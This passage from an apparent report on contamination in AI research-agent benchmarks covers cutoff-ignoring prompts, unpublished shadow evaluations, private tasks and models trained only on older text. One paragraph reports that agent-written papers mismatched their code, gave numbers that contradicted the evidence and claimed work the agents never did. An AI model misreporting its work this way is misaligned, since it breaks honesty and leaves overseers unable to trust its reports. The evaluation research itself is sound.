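The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that instruction on nine models with about 470 yes-or-no forecasting questions from Metaculus. The answers to some questions became known before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the rest after the latest one. If the instruction worked, the models should have forecast both groups equally well.

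The models did much better on the older questions, and the instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. The newer questions weren't much harder, since human forecasters scored 0.243 on them and 0.232 on the older ones (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered the last quarter of 2024, but GPT-5.1's did not. On questions from those months, DeepSeek scored 0.136 under the instruction and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two were about level on later questions.

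The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder for a model to ignore. If so, a method that many later papers explain, such as SDPO, would be harder to ignore than an obscure one.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it followed the instruction. When the models wrote out their reasoning under the instruction, about 98% of their answers contained no reference to later events, but the gap remained. Some lapses were obvious, though. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that it was certain and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratifications, which took place that year.

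*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests which kinds of knowledge a prompt can suppress. Models were told to pretend their knowledge ended at an earlier date, and the prompt succeeded if it changed a model's answer to the one that fitted that date. The average success rate was 82.5% for facts, such as who was president, 70.0% for the meanings of words, and only 19.2% when a later event affected the answer but wasn't mentioned in the question. For example, a model with a pretended cutoff of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them.

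The two studies disagree about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Li and colleagues' test, these models had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.086 against 0.064). Gao and colleagues found that they did far better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 scored 72% and OpenAI's o3 scored 48%, compared with about 15% for two other models.

The scoring probably explains much of this difference. Gao and colleagues offered two answers to each indirect question, so a model could remember that the Games took place in 2021 and still deliberately choose 2020. A research task doesn't supply an alternative answer. An agent that remembers SDPO can avoid it, but it can't work out what it would have tried if it had never read about SDPO.

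Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the prompt by adding two short steps. The model first states its pretended cutoff in a sentence, then recalls relevant facts from before that date, with their years. The table shows how often models correctly answered indirect questions like the one about the Olympics.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
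|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 39% | 51% | 62% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 33% | 25% | 61% |
| With both recall steps | 59% | 66% | 70% |

The recall steps helped every model, but at least 30% of the answers were still wrong. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leads a model to bring up events from after the cutoff.

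These three studies used questions with short answers, whereas Zyskind's test of novelty judgements is closer to research. Its prompts gave the original submission deadline as the current date, yet the models still called many new ideas old. A cutoff instruction is easy to add, but evaluators can't assume that it stops memory from affecting the score.

### Questions that nobody has publicly answered

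A model can't have learned an answer that nobody has published. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduces "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors review the result. The two papers used were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data reaching a type of model that makes predictions from tables.

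The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, graphics processors and access to the open web. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then scored the agents' papers on a conference scale from 1 to 6. They gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents could do the engineering, and the authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents had no access to the papers, so this similarity is not necessarily a sign of memory. A proposal can resemble a paper's starting point simply because that is a sensible place to start.

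The agents then gave up on these hypotheses after small tests, often on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A repeat of the other task with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions themselves, so they may have undervalued a different approach. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk by having scientists set the success criteria before any agent started. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, followed up their own papers by proposing 15 studies that they believed nobody had published. One is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its results fail.

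Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and had unrestricted internet access and no time limit. The paper it wrote had to pass three checks: integrity (for example, every reported number had to match the experiment logs), completeness, and whether it met the scientist's conditions. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none passed all three checks. 114 papers failed the integrity check, most often because a paper didn't match its code, reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, or claimed work the agent had never done. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4.

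The count of zero is partly due to strict marking. A paper had to pass every item, and 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files or records. If passing 90% of the items had been enough, Astra would have met the scientists' conditions on 4 of its 15 papers. But 83 submissions also missed the scientific targets, which better record-keeping would not have fixed.

It is also unclear how well a person would have done. Unlike rediscovery tasks, which someone has already solved, these follow-ups have never been carried out, and some may be impossible under the conditions set. GPT-6 Astra was the automated judge and also ranked first among the agents, so a second judge from another company would be a useful check.

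Agents have done much better on other private tasks. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wrote eight machine learning problems from scratch and kept them secret. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, so the tested model's own programming skill matters much less. Each run can use one graphics processor for 40 hours.

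Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline. Their main measure is the expert's computing time divided by the computing time the model needs to reach the same result. If the expert took 20 hours and the model took 10, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it probably exceeded the expert baseline.

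The type of task probably explains much of the contrast with the other two tests. TasteVal's agents could get a reliable score for each attempt, usually within ten minutes, and improve it by tuning or combining known techniques. Agents working on an open research question have no such score to guide them. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the TasteVal agents' submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature, nor did it find any in the experts' submissions. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

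### What unpublished questions cost

These tests have 2, 15 and 8 tasks, and adding more is expensive. An expert attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, including pay and computing, compared with $282 for a run with Opus 5.5. If each of the 24 experts made one attempt, the human baseline alone cost about $219,000. Shadow evaluations need authors willing to share unpublished work and spend days reviewing an agent's version of it.

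Secrecy also stops outsiders from repeating the work. Nobody else can run TasteVal's tasks, and the researchers behind the shadow evaluations withheld the detailed logs for the paper that was still unpublished. Lee and colleagues instead released their code, data and records of the agents' work. *Beyond fabrication*, a later study of misattributed numbers in AI-written papers, could therefore reuse all 135 submissions. But later models can now train on the questions, the conditions for success and the submissions.

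A shadow evaluation protects against memory only until the original paper comes out. The persona paper is already public, so a model trained after its publication may know the answer. Private tasks can last longer, but testing a company's model usually means sending the task to that company's computers. The task then stays out of future training data only if the company keeps it out.

### Replacing old papers with newer ones

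A benchmark builder can also keep using published papers but choose only those newer than every model in the test, as Zyskind did with papers from COLM 2026. Few papers qualify. Li and colleagues point out that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs, which leaves the fewest usable questions, and that a fair comparison needs questions newer than all the models' cutoffs. If one of the models is GPT-6 Astra, which has some training data from as late as 6 August 2026, every paper must have first appeared after that day.

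*ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a system that proposes research problems and hypotheses. Its developers tested it against papers published after 1 January 2026. Like Paleka and colleagues, they treat a model's release date as the safer dividing line, though a paper published after that date may have a preprint from before it.

A judge model may also remember recent papers. GLM-5.1, one of the three judges in that test, came out in April 2026 and may have trained on papers from early that year. If so, it could label a hypothesis as existing work because it remembered the paper meant to confirm it. Benchmark builders therefore have to check the training cutoffs of the judges as well as those of the models they judge.

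Replacing the papers makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, because one set may be harder than another. Suppose an older model scores 30 on the spring papers and 24 on the autumn papers. The autumn set is harder, so a newer model that scores 30 on it is 6 points ahead of the older one, even though each scored 30 in its own round. Running the same older model on every set would reveal these differences in difficulty. An open model is the safer choice, since a company can withdraw a model that it alone hosts.

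### Models trained only on older text

In principle, a model that has never seen text from after a certain date has no later knowledge to suppress. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on English text from before 1931. They mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In this rediscovery task, the model could not remember the answer.

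Existing models of this kind are far too weak for such a task. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of computer programs and asked for new ones. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign.

More recent cutoffs allow much more training text. In *DatedGPT* (2026), Yan, Tang and colleagues trained twelve small models, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained a larger model, TypewriterLM, on text from 1700 to 1913. The table compares these models with two trained without a deliberate date limit. The tests are HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

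| Model | Training text | Parameters | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 36% | 28% |
| talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 50% | 36% |
| DatedGPT, 2024 version | Web text up to 2024 | 1.3 billion | 54% | 35% |
| SmolLM | No deliberate limit | 1.7 billion | 56% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | No deliberate limit | 4 billion | 66% | 52% |

The scores come from two studies, but both also tested an older model, GPT-2 XL, and its results differed by no more than two points between them. DatedGPT scores about the same as SmolLM, which is slightly larger, so a recent date limit by itself seems to lower scores only a little. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained models with up to 4 billion parameters that came close to ordinary models of similar size but remained behind on several tests.

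The models are weak mainly because they are small and, for early dates, because there is too little text to train on. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, every version of DatedGPT in the main comparison scored 23% or 24%, which is no better than guessing. Such a model couldn't carry out a research project, with or without a search tool. Training each one took about 2,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor (GPU), or about 24,000 hours for all twelve. A version large enough to work as a research agent would take far more GPU time, and each earlier cutoff would need another model.

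Later information can also get into the training text. Talkie could identify the US president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War. Levine and colleagues explain that old books can have modern introductions or footnotes, and some documents carry the wrong date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and estimates that known later material makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of the collection. In a collection of 3.1 billion words, the higher figure would be about 12 million words.

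DatedGPT avoids one common source of such leaks by dating each page to when a web crawler saved it, since the saved copy cannot include later edits. But the worked examples that teach a model to follow instructions can also introduce later knowledge, especially if a current model writes them. Yan and colleagues had a current model write theirs, but kept only examples whose words all came from a document of the right year or were common connecting words. The list of word pieces into which a model divides text can also leak information. *SciTBERT* (2026) warns that if developers build this list from later text, a term that only became common later may already have its own entry.

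For now, these models are more useful for measuring the effect of memory. DatedGPT used its models to judge whether news headlines from 2014 to 2024 were good or bad for a company's share price. It compared judgements by models whose training data ended the year before each headline with those by the 2024 model, which could have read about what happened next. A one-standard-deviation rise in the judgements was associated with a 0.283% higher return the next day for the earlier models and 0.330% for the 2024 model.

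Memory therefore seems to have raised the measured effect by about a sixth. Some of the difference could come from the 2024 model being slightly better in general, though Yan and colleagues think that unlikely. Owen and Bye would have needed a similar comparison to measure how much GPT-6 Astra gained from remembering SDPO. Yan and colleagues could make theirs because the models they used were small enough to train many times.

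### Which remedies still need date-restricted search

These remedies deal with what a model remembers, but most of them leave the target paper available online.

| Remedy | Suitable search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later knowledge | Date-restricted | The agent could look up what it is pretending not to know |
| Unpublished question | Live at first, date-restricted for later repeats | The answer goes online when the paper comes out |
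| Private task written from scratch | Live, with regular checks | Someone may publish a solution to a similar problem |
| Papers newer than every model | Date-restricted | The target paper is online, and the models lack the recent work that led to it |
| Model trained only on older text | Date-restricted, using copies saved before the limit | A single modern page could reveal what the training left out |

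Unpublished questions are the main exception. Lee and colleagues left the internet unrestricted because the scientists knew of no published version of the follow-ups. But a scientist can miss a recent preprint, and another team may publish the same idea later, so evaluators should search for each question again before every new round of testing.

A builder with an unpublished question can also save the corpus before the first run so that the test can be repeated later. The answer isn't public yet, so later edits can't have added it to the saved papers. If the target paper came out in October, an evaluator could still use the question in December to test a model released in September, which couldn't have trained on the published paper. The saved corpus would give that model the same literature the first agents had. A model trained after October might have memorized the answer, so testing it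 would require a new question.
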